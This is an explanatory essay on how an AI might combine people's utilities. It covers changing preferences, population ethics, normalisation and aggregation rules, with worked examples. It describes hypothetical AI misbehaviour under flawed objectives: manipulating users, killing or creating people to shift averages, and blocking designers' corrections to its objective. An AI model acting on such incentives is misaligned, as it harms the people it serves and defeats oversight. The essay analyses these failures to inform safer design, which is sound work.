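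The myopic rule considers only the present moment, which prevents slow manipulation but encourages quick tricks. A recommender system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait every time, although each piece reduces the user's trust and later enjoyment. A system that plans further ahead can account for this harm, but also for the benefits of patiently changing the user. For a simple case with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the best long-run average score is higher after the change, a real-time AI that plans far enough ahead will always make it. Hibbard wants the AI to give a lot of weight to the distant future, so it is even more important that future selves don't do the judging.

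The constrained and ParetoUD rules are safer but may leave the AI unable to act. Under ParetoUD, the AI may adopt a plan only if every version of the person that could come about considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among those plans, it picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This permits changes that every version welcomes, such as learning to swim. But a version of Bob that only brainwashing could produce can also veto what the AI does for the ordinary Bob.

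The numbers do not show which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. If the AI introduced Bob to classical music instead of conspiracy theories, and he disliked it at first but loved it later, many people would think the AI had done him a favour.

A designer could also average over Bob's selves as if they were separate people. With equal weights, the −100 and the 100 cancel out, so any extra weight on either Bob decides the result. Philosophers still disagree about what is good for a person whose values change, a debate for which Carroll and colleagues cite Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic anyway, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. That is a good reason to hope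 for a decent assistant, but an AI that maximises an explicit objective still needs one of these rules or a similar one.

### Deaths, births and copies

An AI that averages only over living people can raise the average by killing dissatisfied people. If Carl died, removing his 0.1 would raise the bypass's average from 0.60 to 0.85.

Hibbard keeps people on the list after they die and sets their ratings to zero. If the three residents' future selves judge the bypass, Carl's death now lowers the bypass's average to 0.57, so the AI gains nothing from his death alone. But his death reduces the total by only 0.1, so the AI would accept it if taking over his land raised Ann's and Ben's ratings by more than 0.05 each. Using the residents' present judgement protects Carl better, because he can object to the plan while he is alive, and Ann and Ben may be appalled by it too.

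Hibbard also considered removing people from the list only once they had actually died. This wouldn't give the AI a reason to kill them, but it would be another change to the AI's goal that conflicts with what it is maximising. Counting the dead as zero avoids the conflict. However, zero is the lowest possible rating, so under this rule no death can count as better than staying alive, even for a patient in agony who wants to die. Dolores would instead ask the person's original self to rate the death, so a death they wanted could raise the score.

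An AI that maximizes the average also has an incentive to create people who report high utility. If it adds 997 simple minds that always report 1, the average across them and the three residents rises from 0.60 to more than 0.99, although nothing has changed for the residents. Copies can also decide a dispute. If Ben makes one copy of himself and it counts as a person, the average utility of the park falls from 5 to 3.3, the split stays at 6, and the housing rises from 5 to 6.7, so the AI chooses the housing Ben wants.

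Dolores answered both problems by requiring an action to maximise the utility of all foreseeable minds and also that of all minds currently alive. Creating happy minds that use up resources living people will need would fail this test, and so would creating an army of clones. Taken literally, though, the rule requires one action to be best for both groups, so no action qualifies if present people would do best with the park and the larger future population with the housing.

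Hibbard uses a fixed list of the people alive when the acting agent starts, so the agent gains nothing by creating minds that are easy to please. He suggests that the list could expand at each update to include whoever the current members agree is human. This would let in beings "created by novel means" who deserve to have their values represented. But a society that denies some group's humanity could leave that group off the list indefinitely. Hibbard had already suggested this rule in 2012 and warned that allowing the utility function to change could be risky.

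The AI might also interfere. If it expects new members to outvote the current ones, it has the same reason to block their admission as it had to preserve the park.

### Average and total views of population

Rules about lists determine whose ratings count, but an AI that can influence how many people exist also has to decide which populations are better. The average and total views both have consequences that most people reject.

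The average view, which kept the newcomers out of the ten-person town, also ranks one person with a welfare of 81 above a million people with a welfare of 80. It can even favour creating people who suffer. If 100 people have a welfare of 90 on a scale where 0 is torture, adding 100 people at 70 lowers the average to 80, while adding five people at 0 lowers it only to about 86. The average view therefore ranks adding the five victims above adding the hundred happy people, a result philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

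The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. If 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad, ten billion people at 90 have a lower total than a trillion people at 1. An AI that added up Hibbard's ratings could even raise the total by creating a person who suffered terribly and rated her life at 0.01, because 0 is the worst rating on his scale.

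Combining the two views doesn't solve the problem. Eckersley notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that if new technology allows a far larger population, the total will far outweigh the average under a fixed exchange rate that may seem sensible for today's population.

He argues that no complete ranking of populations can be satisfactory, relying on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest of them uses four conditions that sound reasonable. With some invented numbers, they work like this:

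- Adding people whose lives are worth living, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make a population worse. So 1,000 people at 91 together with 999,000 people at 1 are at least as good as 1,000 people at 90.
- If the badly off group is large enough, a small gain for them can make up for a large loss to the few who are well off, provided that everyone ends up equal. So a million people at 2 are at least as good as that mixed population.
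- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. So a million people at 3 are better than a million people at 2.
- Some population of equally and very well-off people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. So 1,000 people at 90 are at least as good as a million people at 3.

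Together, the four comparisons imply that the original population of a thousand people is better than itself. This is a contradiction, so any complete ranking must break at least one of the conditions. The total view breaks the last, because it always ranks a large enough number of poor lives higher, and the average view breaks the first.

Having an AI learn its objective from people doesn't avoid this. Eckersley points out that a learned utility function is still a complete ranking, and that the people who train the AI will reveal the same conflict when they compare pairs of outcomes. He adds that learning from existing people may commit the AI to prioritizing their interests. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion as the least bad option, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these conclusions into a machine while people disagree so much.

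He would rather give the AI an uncertain objective. One version is a partial ranking, in which the AI can judge that one population is better than another, that the two are equally good, or that it can't compare them. He proves that to escape a cycle like the one above, the AI has to leave at least two of the comparisons open, because if it left only one open, the others would settle it. In the other version, the AI assigns probabilities, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B and a 30% chance that B is better.

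Eckersley suggests that when the objective doesn't settle a choice, the AI could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal.

Choosing at random can leave the AI with a worse population after several steps. Suppose it can't compare the thousand people at 90 with the mixed population, or the mixed population with the million at 2. It might move from the thousand to the mixed population, and later from there to the million at 2, even though the two remaining conditions make the thousand people at 90 better than the million at 2. To avoid this, the AI would have to remember the options it had already given up.

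Probabilities don't help if the AI uses them to calculate an expected score. A weighted sum of several utility functions is itself a utility function, as Hibbard points out about another proposal. The AI would therefore have a complete ranking again, and the theorem would apply to it.

### What a canonical function would avoid

If everyone shared one canonical utility function, the AI wouldn't need to average people's judgements. Copying Ben, removing Carl or creating a thousand contented minds would not change the function that the AI maximised. The AI also wouldn't gain anything by making people report 0.95, unless the function assigned value to such reports.

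A single human utility function would probably give some weight to people getting what they want, since it is hard to believe in a correct statement of human values that gives this none. The AI could then raise its score by changing what people want, unless the function specified which wants count and how people may acquire them. Specifying the function would therefore require distinguishing legitimate influence from tampering. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged rule, because it relies on one set of preferences that the designers consider correct. They see nothing wrong with this if the designers choose well, but it still requires a moral judgement, and the AI may lead people away from the preferences it is serving, as it did with Derek.

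The function would also have to rank 80 years at 0.7 against 40 years at 0.8, and a small happy population against a large poor one. These comparisons would then have correct answers, but Arrhenius's theorem applies to a canonical function as much as to an average. A function that ranks every population must break one of the four conditions, so the correct statement of human values would include something many people find very hard to accept.

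A correct utility function would not need updating as people changed, so an AI could refuse to alter it without doing harm. But designers would have only an estimate. If the AI treated that estimate as final, it would have the same reason to block their corrections as Hibbard's agent has to block its updates.

This advantage is much smaller if each person has her own canonical function. The AI couldn't change Ann's function by changing her mood, but it could still change which functions it had to combine by killing, creating or copying people. The designers would need a list of people, a date for drawing it up and a rule for adding to it.

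## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

To average Ann's utilities with Ben's, an AI has to know how much one of her units is worth in his. Their choices don't reveal this, which is why tripling Ann's numbers was enough to turn the field into a park. A judgement that Ann would gain more from the park than Ben would lose is an interpersonal comparison. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, doubted that one could add up different people's happiness, writing that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore, 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

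People make such comparisons anyway, as when a parent gives the only spare circus ticket to the child who wants it more. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, list four ways to make them precise:

- Find the smallest differences in pleasure that each person can notice, and count them all as equal.
- Ask people how satisfied they are and take the answers at face value.
- Have an impartial observer imagine being each person, with that person's tastes, and compare the results.
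- Rescale everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities by a fixed rule.

Counting noticeable differences and taking satisfaction scores at face value both assume that people's perceptions are comparable, so that a seven out of ten from Ann means the same as a seven from Ben. The economist John Harsanyi, who proposed the impartial observer, assumed that all observers would reach the same comparisons, but many critics dispute this. Rescaling people's utilities, called normalisation, requires only their preferences.

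### The same range for everyone

Range normalisation sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. If u(x) is a person's utility for outcome x, the new utility is:

(u(x) − lowest u) ÷ (highest u − lowest u)

Rescaling turns Ann's utilities of 10, 6 and 0 into 1, 0.6 and 0. It turns 30, 18 and 0 into the same numbers, so the result no longer depends on which set was written down for her. Ben's utilities become 0, 0.6 and 1, so the split has the highest average, 0.6.

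Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's utilities. But an AI that couldn't combine them could serve only one person, and a powerful AI would make that person a dictator. He compares his limits of 0 and 1 on every rating to the principle of "one person, one vote".

His rule is looser than range normalisation, because nobody has to use the whole scale. If Carl's ratings all fall between 0.4 and 0.6, he has a fifth of the influence of someone whose ratings run from 0 to 1. Carl may be easy to please, or he may just dislike giving extreme answers.

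Either rule stops the utility monster that worried Dolores. If Ann's utilities were 10,000, 6,000 and 0, an AI that added them to Ben's without rescaling them would always build the park. After normalisation, her strongest preference counts for no more than his. But normalisation treats a utility monster the same way as someone who simply has more at stake. Fleurbaey and Zuber mention an example from Luce and Raiffa, in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over a dollar. If winning and losing the dollar are the only outcomes, range normalisation makes the dollar count equally for both.

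Amartya Sen questioned whether the rule was especially fair, since other rules are just as symmetrical. One of them sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and makes all of that person's utilities add up to 1. Dolores described the proposal in both ways, as a common range and as an equal share of the machine's utility that each person could distribute among possible futures. These rules can give different results. Suppose Ann has to agree with Dan, who wants the housing and thinks the other two plans are equally bad. With a common range, the park and the housing tie at 1. With equal shares, Dan's housing wins with 1, while Ann's park gets only 0.625 because her remaining 0.375 goes to the split.

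Kenneth Arrow objected that adding an option can change how a normalised sum ranks the existing ones. Suppose someone adds a landfill to the council's list. Ann gives it −10, and Ben gives it 0, the same score he gives the park.

| | Park | Split | Housing | Landfill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, three plans | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Ben, three plans | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | |
| Total | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | |
| Ann, four plans | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
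| Ben, four plans | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Nobody wants the landfill, but it horrifies Ann so much that including it on her scale shrinks the differences between her scores for the other plans, and as a result Ben now gets the housing he wants.

### An odd number of stars

In the 2012 discussion, a commenter gave Dolores a stranger example. A and B have identical preferences, except that A strongly prefers there to be an odd number of stars in the Milky Way. To add numbers, suppose an ice cream is worth 1 to each of them and an odd number of stars is worth 9 to A. A's utilities then run from 0 to 10 and B's from 0 to 1. After range normalisation, an ice cream counts as 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so the AI would rather give one ice cream to B than one each to nine people like A.

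The commenter first said that normalisation would treat A as a utility monster, but agreed that B was the monster after someone else pointed out that A was at a disadvantage. A loses influence over everyday matters because of a wish that nobody can grant.

One reply defended this result by arguing that if A's longing for an odd number of stars spoils everything else, the ice cream should go to someone who can enjoy it. But utilities don't measure enjoyment, and A might never think about the stars while eating. A's 9 means only that A would give up an ice cream for any chance above one in nine of getting an odd number of stars.

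Many real wishes are equally impossible to grant. A widow may want her husband back more than anything an AI could offer her, and range normalisation would then give her less say in everything else.

The formula doesn't work if a person's utilities have no upper or lower limit. Another commenter imagined someone who values each additional kitten as much as the last, so that there is no best outcome to set to 1. The reply was that the universe can hold only a finite number of kittens, M. Each kitten is then worth at most 1/M, so the person's wish for a single kitten barely counts against anyone else's ordinary preferences.

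The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought people's utilities could be compared only if they were bounded. According to a forum summary, *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, he reasoned that if utilities are unbounded, every option is infinitely far from both ends of everyone's scale. If they are bounded, he thought range normalisation was the only correct way to compare them. He also thought this method was unfair, and concluded that well-being can't consist of satisfied preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that Hausman failed to show that there is only one correct method.

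### Dividing by the spread

Variance normalisation instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically lie from that person's average. Everyone's utilities then have the same standard deviation, and so the same variance, which is the standard deviation squared.

If all four combinations of stars and ice cream have equal weight, A's utilities are 0, 1, 9 and 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.53. B's are 0, 1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ice cream then counts as 1 ÷ 4.53, or 0.22, for A and 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, for B. B's ice cream still counts about nine times as much as A's. Here is what happens under both methods if the designers choose other outcomes or weights:

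| Outcomes in the calculation | Range: A's ice cream | Range: B's | Variance: A's ice cream | Variance: B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equal weights | 0.1 | 1 | 0.22 | 2 |
| All four, with a weight of 1 in 1,000 on an odd number of stars | 0.1 | 1 | 1.74 | 2 |
| Number of stars fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With the number of stars fixed, A and B have equal influence under either method. The list of outcomes therefore matters more than the choice of formula. Variance normalisation at least depends on the weights, while range normalisation gives the same result however unlikely an extreme outcome is.

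Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider where the list should come from. The AI could normalise separately for each decision, using only the options available at the time. This would remove the stars from the list whenever the AI is handing out ice cream. But then no decision could matter more to one person than to another, so Ann's mild preference about the colour of a bench would count as much as Carl's wish to keep his home.

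Separate normalisation can also make the AI's preferences cyclic. When there are only two options, it gives equal influence to everyone who isn't indifferent, so the decision becomes a majority vote. For example, three residents might rank the options, from best to worst, as park, split, housing; split, housing, park; and housing, park, split. Two of the three prefer the park to the split, two prefer the split to the housing, and two prefer the housing to the park. Whichever option the AI builds, a majority vote between it and one of the others will favour replacing it.

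Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore prefer to normalise once, across all the decisions that might arise. They weight options by the decision-maker's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, because if the weights changed as it learned, the exchange rate between people's utilities would change too. Under this method, A's share of the ice cream would depend on the probability the AI initially gave to ever being able to destroy a star. People also have different priors, so the designers would have to choose one set of weights for everybody.

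### What the axioms establish

Several economists have tried to derive range normalisation from general principles. Adding up utilities normalised in this way is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Arrow required society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of this requirement that prevents the strength of people's preferences from affecting the result, which is why the landfill can change the winner.

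Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who always prefers a gamble that everybody prefers. The planner's choices reveal an exchange rate between any two people: how much of Ann's chance of her best outcome, rather than her worst, the planner would give up to improve Ben's chance of his best by a given amount. They place three conditions on these rates:

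- Separability: the rate between Ann and Ben depends only on their own preferences. The planner can't give Ben extra weight because his views are unusual, even to protect minorities.
- Invariance: some alternatives are redundant because everyone regards them as equivalent to gambles over the others. If people change their minds only about which gambles these are, the rates stay the same. Together with separability, this prevents the planner from giving less weight to people with bad taste.
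- Anonymity: the planner treats people alike, whoever they are.

Together, these conditions make every exchange rate one to one if there are at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people. Ann considers the landfill worse than any gamble over the other plans, so it isn't redundant for her, and invariance doesn't prevent it from changing the winner.

Börgers and Choo present the conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, and take no position on whether they are ethically attractive. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, argue on ethical grounds that if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two options, and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too. They measure the strength of a preference by the chance of getting one's best outcome instead of one's worst. On this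 measure, Ann prefers the park to the split with a strength of 0.4, and Ben prefers the split to the park with a strength of 0.6.

These are just the differences on the 0 to 1 scale, so the argument assumes the interpersonal comparison it depends on. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is a moral judgement and that it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". If Ann's best outcome would make her ecstatic and Ben's would leave him mildly content, the rule ignores the difference.

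Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors start from a principle of "equal say". They measure a person's influence by how far her utilities are from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence on a decision. The method for giving everyone equal influence depends on how this distance is measured. The ordinary straight-line distance leads to variance normalisation. Counting only the largest gap between a person's utilities and indifference leads to range normalisation. Adding up all the gaps leads to a third method, which equalises the average distance from each person's median utility.

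They tentatively favour variance normalisation because a second argument also supports it. A tiny increase in someone's weight would improve decisions by that person's own standards, and only variance normalisation makes this improvement equal for everyone.

They also object that range normalisation favours people who divide options into two groups. In their example, which concerns moral theories instead of people, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lies and 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. After range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the first theory as the agony is on the second, so the first theory outweighs the second despite her 1% confidence in it, and she has to tell the truth.

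Variance normalisation has the opposite weakness. Suppose there are a million equally weighted outcomes, and one person cares about only one of them. The standard deviation of her utilities is about 0.001 of the distance between her best and worst outcomes, so after normalisation that distance is about 1,000. For someone who considers half the outcomes good and the other half equally bad, the distance is 2. If the AI can ever bring about the outcome she cares about, she can outvote 499 people of the second kind. She may deserve a larger say on that one issue, but she would also be a utility monster of the sort that range normalisation prevents.

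### Calibrating on familiar outcomes

The commenter who invented the odd-stars example found it strange to calibrate people's scales on extreme outcomes that never occur. They suggested using a basket of familiar outcomes instead and wondered whether anyone had tried it.

Fleurbaey and Zuber similarly propose adjusting everyone's utilities so that a small amount of extra consumption at the poverty line has the same value for each person. Among people who dislike risk, anyone below the line then has a stronger claim to extra resources than anyone above it. Range normalisation doesn't guarantee this, because which of two people has priority can depend on the exact shape of their utility functions.

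If we calibrate A and B on ice cream, they have equal influence over who gets it. But A's wish about the stars then counts as much as nine ice creams. An AI that could destroy a star would do so for A even if it had to take an ice cream from each of eight other people. If the wish were worth a million ice creams to A, the AI would take almost a million. Calibrating on familiar outcomes gives people equal influence over ordinary decisions but doesn't stop utility monsters when an AI can do extraordinary things. Designers could cap the highest utilities, but the capped numbers might misrepresent which gambles A would accept.

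The basket also has to contain things that everyone cares about. If Dan barely likes ice cream, making it worth 1 to him might multiply all his other utilities by 100, and he would decide what happens to the field. A larger basket would reduce this problem, though someone would still have to choose what goes into it. Another suggestion in the 2012 discussion was to compare what people would pay for each outcome if they all had the same means.

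### Exaggerated answers

So far, we have assumed that the AI knows everyone's utilities. If it relies on what people report instead, they may gain by exaggerating. With no limit on the numbers people can report, whoever reports the largest one gets their preferred outcome, which is partly why Dolores wanted limits.

Limiting the range of ratings doesn't stop people from misreporting them. In the bypass example, if Carl rates the bypass 0 and the old road 1 instead of giving his true ratings of 0.1 and 0.5, the old road wins by 0.73 to 0.57. Ann and Ben can respond by rating the bypass 1 and the old road 0. The bypass then wins by two votes to one, and the ratings no longer measure how much each person cares.

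Exaggeration is riskier when the same scale covers many decisions. Suppose Ann cares equally about a park and a library, and each accounts for half of her range. If she claims the park matters nine times as much, it counts as 0.9 and the library as 0.1. She is more likely to get the park but may lose the library. The lie helps her if she knows the library is safe anyway.

People can also gain by hiding their wishes. If A claims not to care about the stars, A's ice cream counts as 1 instead of 0.1, and A loses nothing because the AI couldn't have provided the stars anyway. In the 2012 discussion, someone asked whether it would be rational for A to actually stop caring. The reply was that A would do this only if it made A more likely to get what A wants now.

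Simulating people doesn't remove these incentives. If the real Carl would exaggerate when he knew what his answer was for, an accurate model of him would too. The AI could hide the question's purpose from the model or infer Carl's utilities from his choices, but the real Carl could still act more upset about traffic noise than he is while the AI is learning about him.

### When one function needs no common scale

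An AI that serves only Ann doesn't need a common scale, unless it has to combine several possible versions of her, as in June Ku's design.

A canonical function that everyone shares also avoids the problem. If Ann's and Ben's utilities are both U, except for scale, any weighted sum of them is U multiplied by a positive number, plus perhaps a constant, so the weights can't change which future ranks highest.

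The problem returns unless people agree completely, even if the designers have found each person's canonical function. A and B disagree only about the stars, and that difference alone changes who gets the ice cream.

Designers who believe in a shared function may also be unsure which function it is. Suppose an AI is 99.9% confident that the right function follows the average view of population and 0.1% confident that it follows the total view. If the AI scales the two so that they agree about worlds with one person, then in a world of eight billion people, a gain of 1 for everybody is worth 1 on the average view and eight billion on the total view. The AI will then follow the total view in almost every case where the two conflict. If it instead scales them to agree about worlds with 10^100 people, it will follow the average view in almost every such case, even if it is far more confident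 in the total view.

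## Rules for combining utilities and whom they harm

Once everyone's utilities are on one scale, designers still need a formula for combining them. The formula they choose determines whether an AI builds the bypass past Carl's window and what it does when some people want others to suffer.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had given up on the idea that social welfare is a sum of people's utilities. Abram Bergson recommended a welfare function of whatever form suited one's ethical judgements. John Harsanyi brought the sum back in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), with an argument from three premises:

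- Each person's preferences between gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern requirements.
- The welfare function's ranking of gambles meets them too.
- If everyone thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, the welfare function agrees, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the welfare function ranks it higher. Economists call this condition ex ante Pareto, because people judge the gambles before they know the results.

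Harsanyi proved that any such welfare function is a weighted sum of people's utilities, and that everyone's weight is positive.

To see why, suppose Ann and Ben are the only people. If Ann's expected utility is the same under two gambles, and so is Ben's, both are indifferent between the gambles, so the welfare function has to score them equally. Its score therefore depends only on the two people's expected utilities. Let an outcome worth nothing to either person score 0, an outcome worth 1 to Ann alone score a, and an outcome worth 1 to Ben alone score b. Tossing a fair coin between the last two outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. The welfare function has to score this gamble halfway between a and b, because it also meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern requirements. Any certain outcome worth 0.5 to each person must then have the same score. With other probabilities, the same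 reasoning gives an outcome worth x to Ann and y to Ben a score of ax + by.

The premises don't determine the weights a and b, so Ann could count a thousand times as much as Ben. Harsanyi could write the result as a plain sum only by choosing units for each person's utility that make the weights equal, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts this criticism. Later versions of the theorem add an anonymity condition to make the weights equal, but this works only once we know which changes in Ann's and Ben's utilities count as the same size.

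Peter Diamond questioned the second premise in 1967. Suppose a parent has one circus ticket and two equally keen children, and it would be equally good for either child to go. On Harsanyi's premises, tossing a coin is no better than handing the ticket to the older child. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both children a chance. A defender of the premise can reply that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance, but then the AI's utilities have to reflect how people get things as well as what they get.

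### Whether the sum adds up well-being

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how people choose between gambles, while utilitarians want to add up well-being.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Ann's utilities are 1 for the park, 0.6 for the split and 0 for the housing, so her well-being under the split is 0.36. Ben's numbers are the same with the park and the housing reversed. The split has the highest total utility, at 1.2, but its total well-being is 0.72, compared with 1 for the park or the housing. Adding the utilities therefore gives extra weight to people who are badly off, as many critics of utilitarianism want.

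Harsanyi thought the objection was only about words. In his view, if Sen agreed to maximise a weighted sum of these utilities but refused to call them welfare, he was carrying out a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen explained his own welfare numbers in an imaginary dialogue, where the character who speaks for him says they come from introspection. Greaves sides largely with Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" probably had no meaning precise enough to determine whether the split gave Ann 0.36 or 0.6, so Harsanyi was free to use gambles to settle it.

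Even if she is right about the word, the theorem supports adding the ratings that Hibbard's agent collects only if people also choose between gambles by their expected rating.

### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's proof assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ann is 70% sure the park would win a vote on the field, and Ben is 70% sure the housing would win. On their original scales, each values the vote at 7 by their own forecast and the split at 6. They both prefer the vote, although their forecasts can't both be right. If the park's real chance is p, the vote is worth 10p to Ann and 10(1 − p) to Ben, for a total of 10 whatever p is, while the split is worth a total of 12. An AI that adds their utilities using its own forecast will therefore choose the split, even though both prefer the vote.

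In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Philippe Mongin found that when people differ in both beliefs and values, a welfare function with consistent beliefs and values of its own generally can't satisfy ex ante Pareto while giving weight to everyone.

Suppose Ann is 80% sure that a station will open next year, and Ben is only 20% sure. Ann is indifferent between a benefit worth 1 if the station opens and a benefit worth 0.8 for certain. Ben doesn't care which she gets, so the AI should be indifferent too. If the AI gives Ann any weight, it can be indifferent only if it assigns an 80% probability to the station opening. Now suppose Ben is offered a benefit worth 1 if the station opens or 0.2 for certain. By the same reasoning, the AI has to assign a probability of 20%. It can satisfy both requirements only by giving Ann or Ben no weight.

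Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont concluded that ex ante Pareto is too strong a requirement, because people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. Hibbard's AI also relies on its own forecasts instead of people's. This makes sense if it predicts better than they do, but it may still reject a plan they all support.

### The mean, the minimum and the square root

Ann, Ben and Carl rated the bypass 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the old road 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Three rules combine their ratings as follows:

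| Rule | X: build the bypass | Y: keep the old road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.57 | X |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | Y |
| Mean of the square roots | 0.72 | 0.75 | Y |

The rule of using the minimum comes from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) argues that economic inequalities should be of the greatest benefit to the worst off. Rawls thought people would choose this principle if they had to set the rules of society without knowing their own place in it. Applied to ratings, the principle becomes "maximin", or making the lowest rating as high as possible.

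Hibbard rejects maximin. He thinks it is politically unrealistic, because even the most progressive societies help people other than the worst off. Under maximin, an AI would raise Carl's utility from 0.10 to 0.11 rather than raise a million people's from 0.2 to 1. Maximin also fails if one person rates every future 0, because the minimum is then always 0 and the AI has no reason to do anything for anyone. Under the mean, that person adds the same amount to every future's score and so doesn't affect the choice.

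Deaths cause a further problem when the person about to die has the lowest rating. If the AI counts them as 0 or keeps their last rating, it may be unable to raise the minimum. If it drops them from the calculation or gives them a higher number, it may gain by letting them die or even by killing them.

Hibbard therefore applies a function f to each rating before averaging. The function is increasing but concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, so raising a low rating adds more than raising a high one by the same amount. If f is the square root, for example, raising Carl's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13 to the sum of the square roots, while raising Ben's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.05. Hibbard compares the function to progressive taxation and to welfare programmes for people on low incomes.

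He leaves the choice of f open, although that choice determines how much protection a minority has. If f raises each rating to the power k, then k = 1 gives the mean and k = 0.5 gives the square root. The AI builds the bypass if k is above about 0.77 and keeps the old road if k is lower. Even with the square root, the AI builds the bypass if one more person gives the same ratings as Ann, so Carl's protection also depends on how many neighbours he has.

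### The price of protecting the worst off

Suppose a fair coin would give one of two people a utility of 1 and the other 0, while a safe option would give each of them 0.45. Each expects 0.5 from the coin, so both prefer it. But the AI chooses the safe option, because the mean of the square roots of their utilities is 0.67 with the safe option and 0.5 however the coin lands. This violates ex ante Pareto. The AI would choose any safe option that gave each person more than 0.25, so both could lose almost half of what they expected. A maximin AI would refuse the coin even if the safe option gave each person only 0.01.

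We could apply the square root to people's expected utilities instead. The coin then scores 0.71, and the AI agrees with the two people. But once the coin has landed, the result scores only 0.5, so the AI will switch to the safe option if it still can, breaking its promise to the winner every time. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule other than a weighted sum will have some problem of this kind, because only a weighted sum satisfies all three premises.

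Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve reject ex ante Pareto in *Decide As You Would with Full Information!* In the coin example, if the AI knew the coin would land heads, it would choose the safe option to protect the loser, and if it knew the coin would land tails, it would do the same for the other person. Since the AI would refuse the gamble whatever it learned, accepting it out of ignorance seems odd. This is a good argument for anyone who already thinks that 1 and 0 is a worse result than 0.45 each, but someone who adds utilities doesn't think so.

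The conflict also depends on treating 0, 0.45 and 1 as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If they are ratings, and each person chooses between gambles by the expected square root of the rating, then both people, like the AI, prefer the safe option. The AI would then be adding their utilities, as Harsanyi recommends. Designers who want to know whether a concave rule contradicts people's preferences or matches them have to ask people which gambles they would choose.

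The loss also shrinks when people face many such gambles. Over a hundred independent tosses, both people's averages will nearly always lie between 0.2 and 0.8, which makes the mean of their square roots higher than the square root of 0.45. An AI that applied the rule to people's lifetime averages would therefore accept the tosses, while one that applied it to each toss separately would refuse them all.

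### Wishes to harm other people

All these rules count a wish to hurt somebody the same as any other wish. In his correspondence with Muehlhauser, Hibbard proposed a "semantic surgery" that would remove such wishes from the values that go into the AI's utility function, without changing the people who hold them. He didn't say how to do this.

A concave rule helps to some extent. Suppose everyone else in a town would slightly enjoy seeing Carl driven out. They rate that future 0.80 and the one where he stays 0.79, while Carl rates them 0 and 0.80. An AI that maximises the mean utility drives him out if there are more than 80 of them. If it maximises the mean of the square roots, it does so only if there are at least 160. Maximin would protect Carl here, but it gives great power to anyone hard enough to please. If a zealot gives a 0 to every future in which Carl stays, and Carl rates exile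 0.05 rather than 0, driving him out raises the minimum from 0 to 0.05.

Majority voting can be worse. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg considers an AI that always picks the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, the AI does it. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea because it might start a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk, so a voting rule that is safe for elections may not be safe for an AI.

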